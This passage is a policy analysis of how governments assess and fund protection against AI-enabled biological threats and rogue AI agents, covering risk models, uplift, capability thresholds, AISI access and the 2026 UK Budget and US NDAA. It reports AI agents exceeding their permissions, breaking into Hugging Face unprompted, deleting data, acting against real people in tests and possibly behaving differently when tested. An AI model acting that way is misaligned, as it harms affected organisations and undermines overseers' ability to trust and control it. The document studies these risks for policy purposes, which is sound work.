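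The DHS model used an event tree, a technique from nuclear safety. Reactor engineers list what might go wrong in order, such as a pump failing and then a valve sticking, and estimate the chance of each event given the ones before it. They multiply these chances to get the probability of the whole sequence, then multiply that by the damage. The DHS tree had 17 stages, from the terrorists' decision to attack to the detection of the release, and the department ran it for each of 28 biological agents. Experts supplied thousands of probabilities. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and a death toll in the tens of thousands or more.

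The National Academies committee's main objection was that the model's event tree treated terrorists' choices as random events, like the failure of a valve, with probabilities that experts had fixed beforehand. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the model would raise the death toll but leave the chance of terrorists choosing that agent unchanged. Nor would the probabilities change if the government stockpiled a vaccine against one agent and terrorists switched to another. The committee argued that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts should work out what an intelligent enemy would do after seeing the country's defences.

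The committee also found mathematical errors. Suppose terrorists who have carried out one attack have a probability *p* of getting away with each further attack. The expected total number of attacks is then 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 when *p* is 0.9. The department's formula gave 1.25, and a replacement offered in a later briefing gave 91. The committee chose 0.9 only as an illustration, but the model multiplied expected deaths by the expected number of attacks, so such an error could greatly change the estimated risk.

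Another flaw made the results almost useless for budgeting. DHS reported the risk from each of the 28 agents as a share of the total, but didn't publish the total. The committee gave the example of cheap detectors and quick quarantines that cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third of their previous level. Every share would stay the same, so the report would show no benefit from the spending on them. The committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the model until DHS had corrected it.

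DHS (2008) contested nearly all of this in a reply to a draft. It admitted one mathematical mistake but said this had not affected the results. It argued that the probabilities already reflected an intelligent enemy, because the intelligence analysts who supplied them had considered the terrorists' aims and reasoning. It also said that a separate, simpler analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the model's rankings. DHS criticised the committee's alternatives too, some of which assumed that terrorists would choose whatever option did the most damage. It argued that terrorists don't know which option that is, and that even the US government can't always predict it after years of sophisticated modelling. A realistic model would have to use the damage that terrorists expect, and there is very little data on that.

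DHS was right about the limits of terrorists' knowledge, but its defence of the fixed probabilities works only until the government acts on the results. Even if an analyst correctly judges that terrorists favour a certain agent, that judgement goes out of date once the government funds defences against the agent and the terrorists find out. The committee accepted that its own approach would overstate the risk because it assumes a capable enemy, but said the approach didn't require anyone to predict what terrorists would do.

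AI makes this old disagreement harder to ignore. In 2008, DHS could say that terrorists were unlikely to analyse their options in much detail. If an AI agent can compare options for them, they may behave more like the committee's well-informed enemy.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, criticises the department's assessments for a different reason. It argues that they emphasise severe scenarios and what is technically possible, and take little account of what is known about enemies' intent and capability. The assessments therefore don't show how worried the country should be about bioterrorism compared with other terrorism or ordinary infectious disease, a comparison that a finance ministry has to make.

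### How to assess a danger without intent

The formula fails for an agent that acts unprompted. It puts both threat and risk at zero when intent is zero, yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to.

One solution is to estimate how often agents exceed their permission instead of judging their intent, as safety engineers do for accidents. Suppose agents exceed their permission in one task out of 100,000, and a country's businesses give them 10 million tasks a day. That makes 100 unauthorized actions a day, and an assessor can then ask how many would do serious damage. This rate is easier to measure for agents than for terrorists, because a laboratory can run the same agent on the same task a thousand times and count the violations.

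Nobody has published either number for ordinary use, and AISI's rate comes from unusual test conditions. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The rate changes with each new model, so a government has to keep measuring it.

The National Risk Register would presumably class an AI agent's unprompted break-in as non-malicious and assess its likelihood over five years. But METR's figures suggest that agents are changing quickly, so a five-year estimate would be close to guesswork. A period of two years or less makes more sense, whether or not anyone means harm.

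### Uplift and marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra danger that results when an AI system gives people uplift over the other means available:

marginal risk = risk with the AI system − risk without it

A model could provide a large uplift without adding any marginal risk, for example by making people ten times better at picking a lock that no building has used since 1920. But even a small uplift could matter if it helped many dangerous people with the one thing they couldn't do.

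Both measures depend on what the new model is compared with. It may add little compared with last year's model, but much more compared with a search engine. If each of five successive models makes people 20 per cent more capable than the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though people end up about two and a half times as capable. A fixed baseline prevents this, and OpenAI used one in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which measured the help its models might give a novice in biology against the tools available in 2021.

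Assessments can also overstate the risk from a model by counting abilities that people would soon get elsewhere. Openly downloadable models soon catch up with today's most capable models, so keeping one company's model off the market may delay a danger without preventing it.

Small uplifts can also multiply across the steps of a long task. Hong and colleagues estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. Suppose a project has five steps that must all succeed, and AI multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4. The chance of finishing the project is then multiplied by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. If each step had a 50 per cent chance without AI, the chance of finishing would rise from 3 per cent to 17 per cent.

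The uncertainty also compounds. Raising the ends of the trial's 95 per cent interval, 0.74 and 2.62, to the fifth power gives about 0.2 and 120. On this reasoning, AI might cut an attacker's chances by four-fifths or multiply them by more than a hundred.

In most cases, AI cannot raise a person's chance of completing a five-step task 120-fold, because no probability can exceed 1. If each step has a 50 per cent chance of success without AI, making every step certain would raise the overall chance only 32-fold. For a 120-fold gain, five equally likely steps would each have to start below about 38 per cent, and the person's chance of finishing all five without AI would be less than 1 in 100.

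The calculation also assumes that AI helps equally with every step, but it may not help at all with some, such as renting a building without making the landlord suspicious. If AI doesn't help with one of the five steps, the overall increase falls from 5.4-fold to 3.8-fold. Using the interval's ends in this way assumes that the uplift is at the same extreme in all five steps. The calculation also allows only one try at each step, although a patient person could repeat a failed step, with or without AI.

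The laboratory trial offers a rough check, because its core sequence had three tasks. An uplift of 1.4 on each task would make people 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. The AI group actually did slightly worse than the internet group, but so few people finished that a standard 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, which just includes 2.7. The trial therefore neither supports nor refutes multiplying the uplift across steps. The five-step figure is useful mainly as a warning that a small average effect in a laboratory need not mean a small effect on a whole project.

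### Capability thresholds

AI companies can't directly observe their customers' intentions, so they base their precautions mostly on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the levels High and Critical for several kinds of danger. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it requires safeguards before release. A model at Critical could open up new routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards during development as well.

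These thresholds take the place of a threat assessment. Using them means assuming that someone with bad intentions will get the model, and they distinguish that person only by skill, as a novice or an expert. This assumption is sensible for a company with hundreds of millions of users. It gives the company a rule to apply before release, when there is no evidence of misuse because nobody outside has used the model.

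The rule still requires considerable judgement. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not reached CB-2. Another assessor might have judged this differently. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cyber-attacks, but the publicly released version refuses advanced requests for help with them. A model's threshold level describes its ability before safeguards are added, so it doesn't show how dangerous the released product is.

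A threshold also leaves out how many people would use the ability to do harm. In Righetti's risk model, fewer than one of 20 million science graduates would try to cause an epidemic in a given year. Doubling or halving that number would change the risk a great deal without affecting whether an AI model reaches CB-1. Estimating how many people would try is the hardest part of the assessment, and a ministry would skip it if it concluded that the country was in danger just because an AI model had crossed the threshold.

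Thresholds also leave out the benefits to defenders. Two British government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in official systems, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Attackers can use a weakness until someone fixes it, so the benefit depends on how quickly it is repaired. Narayan, the AI minister, said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the government's average repair time from 50 days to eight, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A model that makes a well-run bank safer may leave a hospital worse off if the hospital takes a year to install updates. Defenders are usually slower in biology because, even if a model designs a vaccine quickly, people still have to test, manufacture and administer it.

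Capability thresholds also don't measure how often an agent will exceed its permissions. A very capable agent that always stays within its instructions may be safer to use than a less capable one that deletes databases without permission.

### Who holds the evidence

Most evidence about new models comes from the companies that make them. These companies have full access and the largest teams, but also a commercial interest in the result, because finding that a model has crossed a threshold can delay a profitable release or make it more expensive. Outsiders usually can't repeat the tests, much as the National Academies couldn't reproduce the DHS results in 2008 without the missing total.

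AISI and CAISI provide a partial check. Both test models under voluntary agreements with developers, so they see only what the companies choose to show them. In September 2026 it became clear that the American government could also affect this access.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

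Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* called it a change of policy and reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Both descriptions could be true, because American testers may have gone first for some time, as they might have done with Astra, while British testers still had access before release.

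The American request is understandable on security grounds. A model that can find unknown flaws in software endangers anyone who hasn't fixed them, and a government might well want a head start on fixing its own. But Britain uses much of the same software, so the delay protects American systems and leaves British ones somewhat less secure.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to TechRadar, he said Britain had worked with the White House to keep its access to the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit described this as a reversal of the American policy. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes more cautiously that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access and that the announcement didn't name every model under test. The announcement therefore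 left open whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The institute's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that it still had access to at least one of the two companies' new models.

Narayan admitted that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". No treaty or law guarantees AISI's access, so a future British decision on how much to spend could depend on tests the institute isn't allowed to run. Having its own experts helps only partly, because they can test a model soon after release, but by then attackers can use it too.

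### Whether to fund protection before the evidence is in

If the methods can't give a reliable estimate of the threat, a government might wait for better evidence or spend money as a precaution. Waiting is risky with biological harm because the clearest evidence would be an attack, and a ministry can't hire microbiologists and equip a laboratory in the week after an outbreak begins. AI models also improve faster than most departments can prepare a business case for funding.

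Severe harm can also justify action even when it is unlikely. Parry and colleagues collected forecasts of the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage, and the median was 0.2 per cent. If the damage were exactly $1 trillion, the expected loss for that year would be $2 billion, and measures that cut the chance by a tenth would be worth $200 million to the world.

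The same calculation makes spending look less worthwhile for a single country. Britain produces about 3 per cent of the world's output, so its share of that benefit would be only some $6 million, far less than the £165 million in the Budget for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The comparison undervalues the initiative in some ways, because $1 trillion is the minimum for one kind of outbreak in the forecast, the calculation leaves out the value of lives, and better disease detection is also useful in ordinary winters. Still, it shows that to justify a programme, the government has to say how much the money would reduce the danger and who else would benefit, as well as describing a frightening scenario.

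The case against precautionary funding is that it has no natural limit. Officials can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology, and multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by millions of deaths can produce whatever figure a department needs. The funding also takes money from other uses, perhaps from hospitals that treat infections people already have. A programme based on severe scenarios can be hard to end, because a year without incidents may mean either that the defences worked or that there was never much danger.

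These objections are strongest against spending that helps only if one particular scenario happens, and much weaker against measures that help whatever the cause. The UK government already plans this way for much of the register, by preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, such as overwhelmed hospitals or a loss of power. Reliable backups, for instance, protect a clinic from a criminal, a careless employee and an AI agent that deletes the appointments, and the government doesn't need to know which of these is most likely.

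Precaution is also a reason to pay for better evidence, which usually costs little compared with the programmes that depend on it. Another laboratory trial with current models would narrow the current range of 0.74 to 2.62. For agents, the cheapest improvement would be to record how many tasks they carry out as well as how many go wrong.

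## How the United Kingdom funded both categories in 2026

The British government was already funding biosecurity and AI model testing before its Budget of 28 October 2026, but mostly as separate subjects. In 2025 it committed £1 billion to national biosecurity centres. That year's Spending Review also gave AISI £240 million, which came from a £2 billion settlement for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. AISI's remit covered biological misuse as well as agents, so some of its money was presumably already going towards both categories.

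The government turned next to cyber defence. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government* promised £90 million to strengthen the defences of small and medium-sized businesses, and asked AI developers to help build AI-based defences. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as technology that finds and repairs software flaws "at machine speed". Ministers were therefore planning to use agents for defence several months before they announced any work on what to do when agents go wrong.

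In its announcement of 12 October, the Cabinet Office said the NCSC and AISI were looking at how to respond to incidents involving agents, and that this would require "new expertise and capabilities". It also promised support for AI verification, meaning ways to check a developer's claims about how it built and tested a system. At present, outsiders mostly have to trust a developer that says, for example, that it removed dangerous biology from a model's training data.

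Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Even incident reporting, the most modest measure, was only under consideration, and she feared it might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an incident, not to AI companies.

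She was right about the wording, since ministers promised mainly to explore and consider things. A week later the government tabled its AI clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but left the details to later regulations. Who has to report, which she also raised, affects whether public money will be well spent. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital can describe the intrusion, but the company running the agent holds the agent's instructions and the record of what else it attacked. Without those records, an investigator will find out little, however large the budget.

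### What the Budget paid for

HM Treasury published most of the AI measures on 24 October, four days before the Budget. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers must have started planning the package before then, but the scare probably made it easier to defend.

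The table lists the security measures. The first two lines together make up the £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative.

| Budget line | Amount | Who runs it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | A new independent non-profit | Use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines and treatments |
| Surveillance and countermeasures | £65m | Split between agencies not stated | Watch for disease and develop treatments for priority pathogens |
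| AISI | £120m | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Test models, do research and develop technical standards |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, with other bodies | Develop agents for cyber defence |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | NCSC | Use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
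| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Not stated | Investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents" |

CPO Magazine reports that GCHQ has a leading role in the Cyber Shield, and Professional Security (2026) places the vulnerability centre at the NCSC. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so GCHQ has a large part in both projects.

HM Treasury did not say in its release how many years any of the security funding covers, which makes the sums hard to judge. It did specify three years for a £23 million grant to the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effect on jobs and growth. AISI's extra £120 million is half the size of its 2025 settlement. If both sums covered the same three years, AISI's average budget would rise from £80 million a year to £120 million. If the new money covered six years, it would add only £20 million a year.

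AISI is already the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the newest models, according to Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. But CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* notes that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion of operating expenses last year, and AISI's extra £120 million is little more than 1 per cent of that. Testing a model costs much less than building one, though. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168, so the main expense was probably the staff who spent five months building the range. AISI may also have to spend some of the new money on containing its tests after the summer's incident.

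techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) points out that the government's plan for outside firms to check AI systems independently has no dedicated funding. techUK, a trade association, had asked for more money for AISI and welcomed the increase. It is also a named partner in the plan for outside checks, so it has an interest in that plan's budget. Still, a government that wants to verify developers' claims will probably need more testers than AISI can employ.

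### Why the published totals differ

Excluding the National Agentic Security Unit, the items in the table total £415 million. Press reports gave higher figures because they included industrial and economic measures.

CNA put the package of 24 October at around £600 million, and its items add up to £621 million. Besides the £415 million in the security lines, it contains £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund (which invests in British AI companies), £60 million for research contracts, £30 million for local partnerships, £23 million for the AI Economics Institute, £18 million for a chip design academy and £15 million for a prize. The security lines make up only about two-thirds of the money, although CNA described all of it as AI security funding in its headline. The true share for security is slightly higher, because HM Treasury says the research contracts will cover AI security and assurance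 as well as health care.

techUK's total after the Budget was more than £700 million. It includes a £60 million AI Pathfinder Fund for work across government, and raises the research contracts from £60 million to £80 million, which brings the sum to £701 million. HM Treasury had also promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs. Neither total counts this separately, perhaps because it overlaps with the money for the AI Economics Institute.

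The National Agentic Security Unit is missing from both lists. Professional Security's account of the Budget reports £154 million "to strengthen cyber defences" and £40 million for the Unit. It is unclear whether the £40 million is part of the £154 million or separate from it.

The Unit's £40 million is probably separate from the £154 million. If the £154 million covers the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, which cost £130 million together, only £24 million is left. Some of that may be for the NCSC's new training centre in Manchester, for which CNA reports an unspecified sum. The £154 million could include the Unit only if it excluded at least part of the Shield or the vulnerability centre, which would be odd because both are plainly cyber defences.

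On this reading, the government's named security lines total £455 million, or £479 million including the unexplained £24 million. The Unit's share is less well documented than the rest, and some of it could have come from another announcement.

### What the biosecurity money buys

The government describes the AI Biosecurity Lab as the first organisation in the world dedicated to AI biosecurity. According to the launch announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, its mission is to help Britain "understand, prevent, detect and respond to" biological threats. Its first work covers only the last two, by detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster.

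If hospitals in Leeds and Bristol each treated two patients with an unfamiliar lung infection, no doctor would see more than two cases, but a model comparing genetic data from both cities might detect that all four patients carry the same virus. That warning would be equally useful whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist, so the Lab is a reasonable precaution even for people who doubt that AI will lead to a biological attack.

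It also means "AI" in the Lab's name refers mainly to AI as a tool. The Lab's initial work doesn't include prevention, which covers the measures aimed most directly at AI-enabled biological harm, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA or stopping a model from giving an attacker guidance.

The time needed for trials and manufacturing limits the benefit of designing vaccines faster. If AI cut vaccine design from three months to three days, but trials and manufacturing still took nine months, people would wait about nine months instead of twelve. The Lab's planned work with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which approves medicines in Britain, could therefore matter as much as its models. The two will prepare for health emergencies together, and the Lab's work will inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines.

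HM Treasury says the other £65 million has to fund stronger surveillance as well as countermeasures, though CNA and Reid describe it as money for countermeasures. At October's exchange rate, it is worth about $87 million. BARDA, the American agency that develops countermeasures, would receive $5.3 billion over three years at its 2026 level of funding. Even allowing for Britain's smaller population, £65 million is more likely to pay for early work on a few products than for a national stockpile.

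Three public bodies will take part in the wider initiative: the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, and the UK Health Security Agency. The Lab itself will be outside government. Reid sees this as part of a pattern in which ministers set up new institutions outside existing departments to study and use AI. AISI doesn't quite fit, because Civil Service World describes it as a directorate of the science department, although it has unusual freedom in how it works.

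An independent Lab may be able to pay salaries closer to those of AI companies and hire faster than a department could. But a minister answers to Parliament for a directorate's mistakes, and might be tempted to disclaim responsibility for an independent body's. An independent Lab may also find it harder to obtain sensitive intelligence. To prepare for deliberate attacks, the Lab would need to know which pathogens hostile states are working on, and the agencies that know this won't share it until they trust the Lab's security.

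The Lab's work will also be dual-use. Scientists can use a prediction of which mutations would let a virus escape a vaccine to work out what the next vaccine has to cover, but an attacker could use it to decide what to build. The government plans a scientific advisory committee for the Lab, with details to follow. It didn't name a director, a site or an opening date in the launch announcement.

### The credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

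The Cabinet Office introduced the Lab as having "up to £300mn" behind it. Only £100 million of this is public money, and the other £200 million is commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Lab can use public money to pay for staff and equipment, but it can spend model credits only on the services of the company that provides them.

OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, along with access to its models and dedicated technical support. Anthropic's contribution could be smaller, for instance if the Lab doesn't use all the credits.

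The credits probably cost the companies much less than £200 million. If a company spends 40p on computing for every £1 it charges, £100 million of credits costs it £40 million, and less if the Lab leaves some unspent. The Lab should value the credits at what it would otherwise have spent, so credits that replace £50 million of planned purchases are worth £50 million to it, whatever their face value.

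The £200 million in credits, about $268 million, would pay for roughly 1.6 million runs at the price of AISI's $168 run, which lasted more than 15 hours. That is enough for a hundred scientists to each start almost nine runs every day for five years. Work in biology will have different costs, and training a specialised model would use up credits much faster, but the Lab may well run short of people to check the results before it runs short of credits.

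The access could be worth more than the credits because ordinary customers can't buy it at the list price. In their public products, developers block many questions about dangerous pathogens, including some that a scientist designing a treatment for one of those pathogens needs answered. But another White House request like the one in September that affected AISI could leave the Lab with older models.

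Accepting such help creates a conflict of interest, because the government must decide how strictly to regulate the companies whose models it wants for the Lab. A minister considering a costly new duty on developers might worry about losing their support for a prominent national project. The two sides also have personal connections. Reid quotes Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister who now leads Anthropic's international affairs, applauding the government's "foresight" in opening the Lab. His career makes it harder to convince a sceptic that the government and the companies deal with each other independently, though it is not evidence of improper influence.

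There are good arguments for the arrangement. The credits go to the Lab, which will use the models to fight disease, and not to AISI, which tests them and has just received £120 million of public money. Britain has no general-purpose frontier model of its own, so the Lab would have to do without the best tools if it refused to work with foreign developers. The Lab will also get models and expertise from Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, but has said only that it "will look to provide" access to its Gemini models.

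This defence holds as long as the Lab works only on detection and treatments. It would be weaker if the Lab began to judge how much the companies' models add to biological risk, because any damaging finding would be about companies the Lab relied on for equipment. Ministers could reduce the problem by leaving such judgements to AISI and publishing the terms of the agreements.

They should also plan for when the credits run out. If the Lab has built all its software around one company's model by then, it will have to pay that company's prices or rebuild its systems. Designing the software to work with several models would cost more at first but would let the Lab change supplier.

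### Paying for agents and for their failures

Healey told the Commons that he wanted to "seize opportunities and guard against the risks" of AI, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). The cyber funding covers both, with more for the opportunities. The Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, which use AI for defence, receive £130 million, while the Unit that deals with agents' failures receives £40 million.

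A challenge fund for British AI and security firms will receive £25 million of the £60 million for the Cyber Shield's first phase. HM Treasury will also look into a regulatory sandbox to help organisations deploy agents for cyber defence, including in critical infrastructure. A regulatory sandbox lets firms try a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with some of the usual rules relaxed. It is different from the closed environments, also called sandboxes, in which developers test agents.

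The case for using agents this way is that attackers' agents now work too fast for people to keep up. In April the Cabinet Office spoke of "autonomously identifying and addressing vulnerabilities at a speed and scale no human can match". Finding a flaw is fairly safe, but repairing it can break something. An agent that updates the software of a water company's pump might close a route for hackers but also stop the pump. The government has so far promised only to scope the sandbox, but a supervised trial should catch such problems while they are small, which is a good reason to have one before agents run widely in essential services.

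The vulnerability centre's job is technically easier because it only has to find weaknesses, but finding more of them won't make firms safer if they already ignore known flaws. The centre will also accumulate a list of unrepaired weaknesses in the country's infrastructure, which hostile states would want to obtain.

Security companies welcomed this spending. In ITPro, Sophos called the vulnerability centre an important opportunity, and Veeam praised the funding for the Shield and AISI. Both companies sell products to organisations worried about cyber-attacks, so their approval is better evidence of demand for such products than of how well the government has divided the money.

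About £230 million of the Budget's £455 million pays for defensive uses of AI, through the Lab, the Shield and the vulnerability centre. Another £160 million, for AISI and the Unit, addresses risks from AI itself. The £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures is mainly for protection against disease. The division is rough, because better defence against hackers also protects against hackers who use AI, and AISI's money covers many risks besides agents and biology. Only the Unit's £40 million is wholly for dealing with unauthorized actions by agents.

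If the money lasted four years and each specialist cost £150,000 a year, including equipment, the Unit could employ about 67 people. That would be enough to investigate serious incidents, but probably not every report. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those cases would involve evidence from several countries.

It also matters which organisation the Unit belongs to. The NCSC and AISI are the obvious candidates because they were already working on how to respond to agent incidents. The NCSC has long experience of handling cyber-attacks, and AISI understands the models. But a Unit inside either might have to investigate its own colleagues, because AISI ran one of the tests in which agents acted against real people, and the NCSC's parent organisation is building the Cyber Shield.

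Britain avoids this problem in aviation by keeping air accident investigators separate from the airline regulator. A separate Unit would be more credible when a government agent caused the damage, but it would have to recruit its own experts while the Lab, AISI and the AI companies all want similar people.

### How secure the money is

techUK regards the funding for AI security and cyber defence as new, in contrast to the Budget's money for quantum technology, which it says the government has repackaged. New money for one project can still come with cuts elsewhere in the same department. LBC's *Healey warns of more ‘hard decisions’ and departmental spending cuts* reports that departments must each cut their capital budgets, which pay for things like buildings and equipment, by 1 per cent between 2027–28 and 2029–30. This will raise about £3 billion towards a £4.7 billion gap in the defence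 investment plan. The AI security lines together come to about a tenth of that gap.

Healey has also warned of "hard decisions" in the spending review due in 2027. New institutions are vulnerable because they have few staff and no long record of results. AISI can point to published tests, and the biosecurity agencies did useful work before anyone described it as AI work. The Unit will find it harder to justify its funding, since a quiet year wouldn't prove that it was working. If it doesn't open until late in 2027, it may have to argue for its next budget before it has finished its first investigation.

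## How the United States funds them

An American president has to ask Congress for money, and Congress often changes the amount and sometimes refuses, whereas a British government with a majority can usually expect Parliament to approve its Budget. An American figure for biosecurity or agentic AI may therefore be a request, a permission to spend or actual money, and these amounts can differ by tens of billions of dollars.

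### From strategy to money

A national security programme normally goes through four stages. The White House publishes a strategy setting out its goals, and the President sends Congress a budget request. Congress then passes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a yearly law that sets defence policy and authorizes spending. Separate appropriations acts then give departments the legal power to spend.

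An authorization does not itself provide any money. Suppose the Pentagon wants an office to investigate AI agents that exceed their instructions. The President might request $50 million for it, and Congress might authorize $60 million in the NDAA and specify who runs it. If the appropriators then provide only $20 million, that is all the office can spend. If they provide nothing, the office can't hire staff, even though it has a legal mandate.

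President Trump submitted his budget request for fiscal year 2027 on 3 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The fiscal year began on 1 October, before Congress had finished either the NDAA or the defence appropriations. This delay is normal. Congress has enacted the NDAA an average of 45 days late since 1977. A stopgap law, or continuing resolution, keeps departments running at roughly the previous year's level. The current one ends on 11 December, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

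Congress can also approve funding through a faster process called reconciliation. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. The administration wants to fund about a quarter of its 2027 defence plans this way. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) asks for $350 billion through reconciliation and $1,100 billion through ordinary appropriations.

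CAISI and the health agencies that develop vaccines get their money from other appropriations bills, outside defence.

### What the AI Action Plan asks for

The main American strategy on both subjects is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. Its biosecurity section has three proposals. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on promises. Suppliers would share data to stop suspicious customers rejected by one company from buying from another. CAISI, the security agencies and research institutions would build tests for national security risks in AI models and keep them up to date.

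The section on frontier models also relies on CAISI, which would lead evaluations of the most powerful systems, in partnership with their developers, for risks that include cyber-attacks and biological weapons. CAISI would also examine foreign AI systems for backdoors, and federal agencies would try to recruit leading AI researchers. The White House later asked American developers to let its own testers evaluate their systems before Britain's testers did.

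The plan says much less about agents that act without authorization. Its closest proposal is a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work.

Most of these proposals would cost the government little, but checking that laboratories follow the rules requires staff, and CAISI has to pay scientists who could earn far more at the companies whose models they test. The plan has no budget of its own, so each agency has to use its ordinary funding or ask Congress for more.

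### AI and biology in the defence acts

Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, and it became Public Law 119-60. Section 224 requires the defence secretary to set up at least one institute for research on AI in national security, and the American Institute of Physics describes a plan to support such institutes through five-year competitive grants. Section 245 covers biological data for AI. Fox News reported that the act also created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to produce long-range forecasts.

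Section 245, which covers a dual-use resource, was a late addition. According to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, neither the House draft nor the Senate draft included it.

The 2027 act could change just as late. The table lists the main provisions in the two bills, with the July section numbers from *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

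| Subject | Section | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| A programme to report, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | 1502 | House |
| Power to ban and remove certain AI platforms | 1522 | House |
| A framework for deploying AI models quickly | 1523 | House |
| A review of policy on autonomous weapons and AI targeting | 1524 | House |
| Permission to create a command for robotic and autonomous systems | 917 | Senate |
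| A department-wide system for using AI agents on a large scale | 1641 | Senate |
| Security standards for agents | 1642 | Senate |
| A strategy for adversarial AI | 1645 | Senate |
| Human oversight of AI | 1653 | Senate |
| Standards for evaluating biological threats from AI models | 1654 | Senate |

These section numbers will probably change when the two chambers merge their bills. In an early House Armed Services Committee draft, for example, the framework for quick deployment was section 1512.

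Sections 1502 and 1642 come closest to treating agents as a risk category. If an agent in a military supply system ordered the wrong parts for a thousand trucks, the incident programme would record the mistake and look for its cause. The security standards might have stopped the agent from placing such a large order. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* says the incident programme would cover AI systems from development and testing through operation. The programme would apply only within the Defense Department, and neither section would help a civilian hospital whose agent deleted its appointments. Britain's proposed duty to report agent incidents, by contrast, is meant for essential services such as hospitals.

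Under Section 1654, the defence secretary would write standards for evaluating a danger that the AI Action Plan already directs CAISI to help evaluate. Two sets of tests might catch more problems than one set, since the Pentagon knows more about biological weapons and CAISI works more closely with developers. But if the two sets gave different results for a model, the bill's supporters would have to explain whose result counted.

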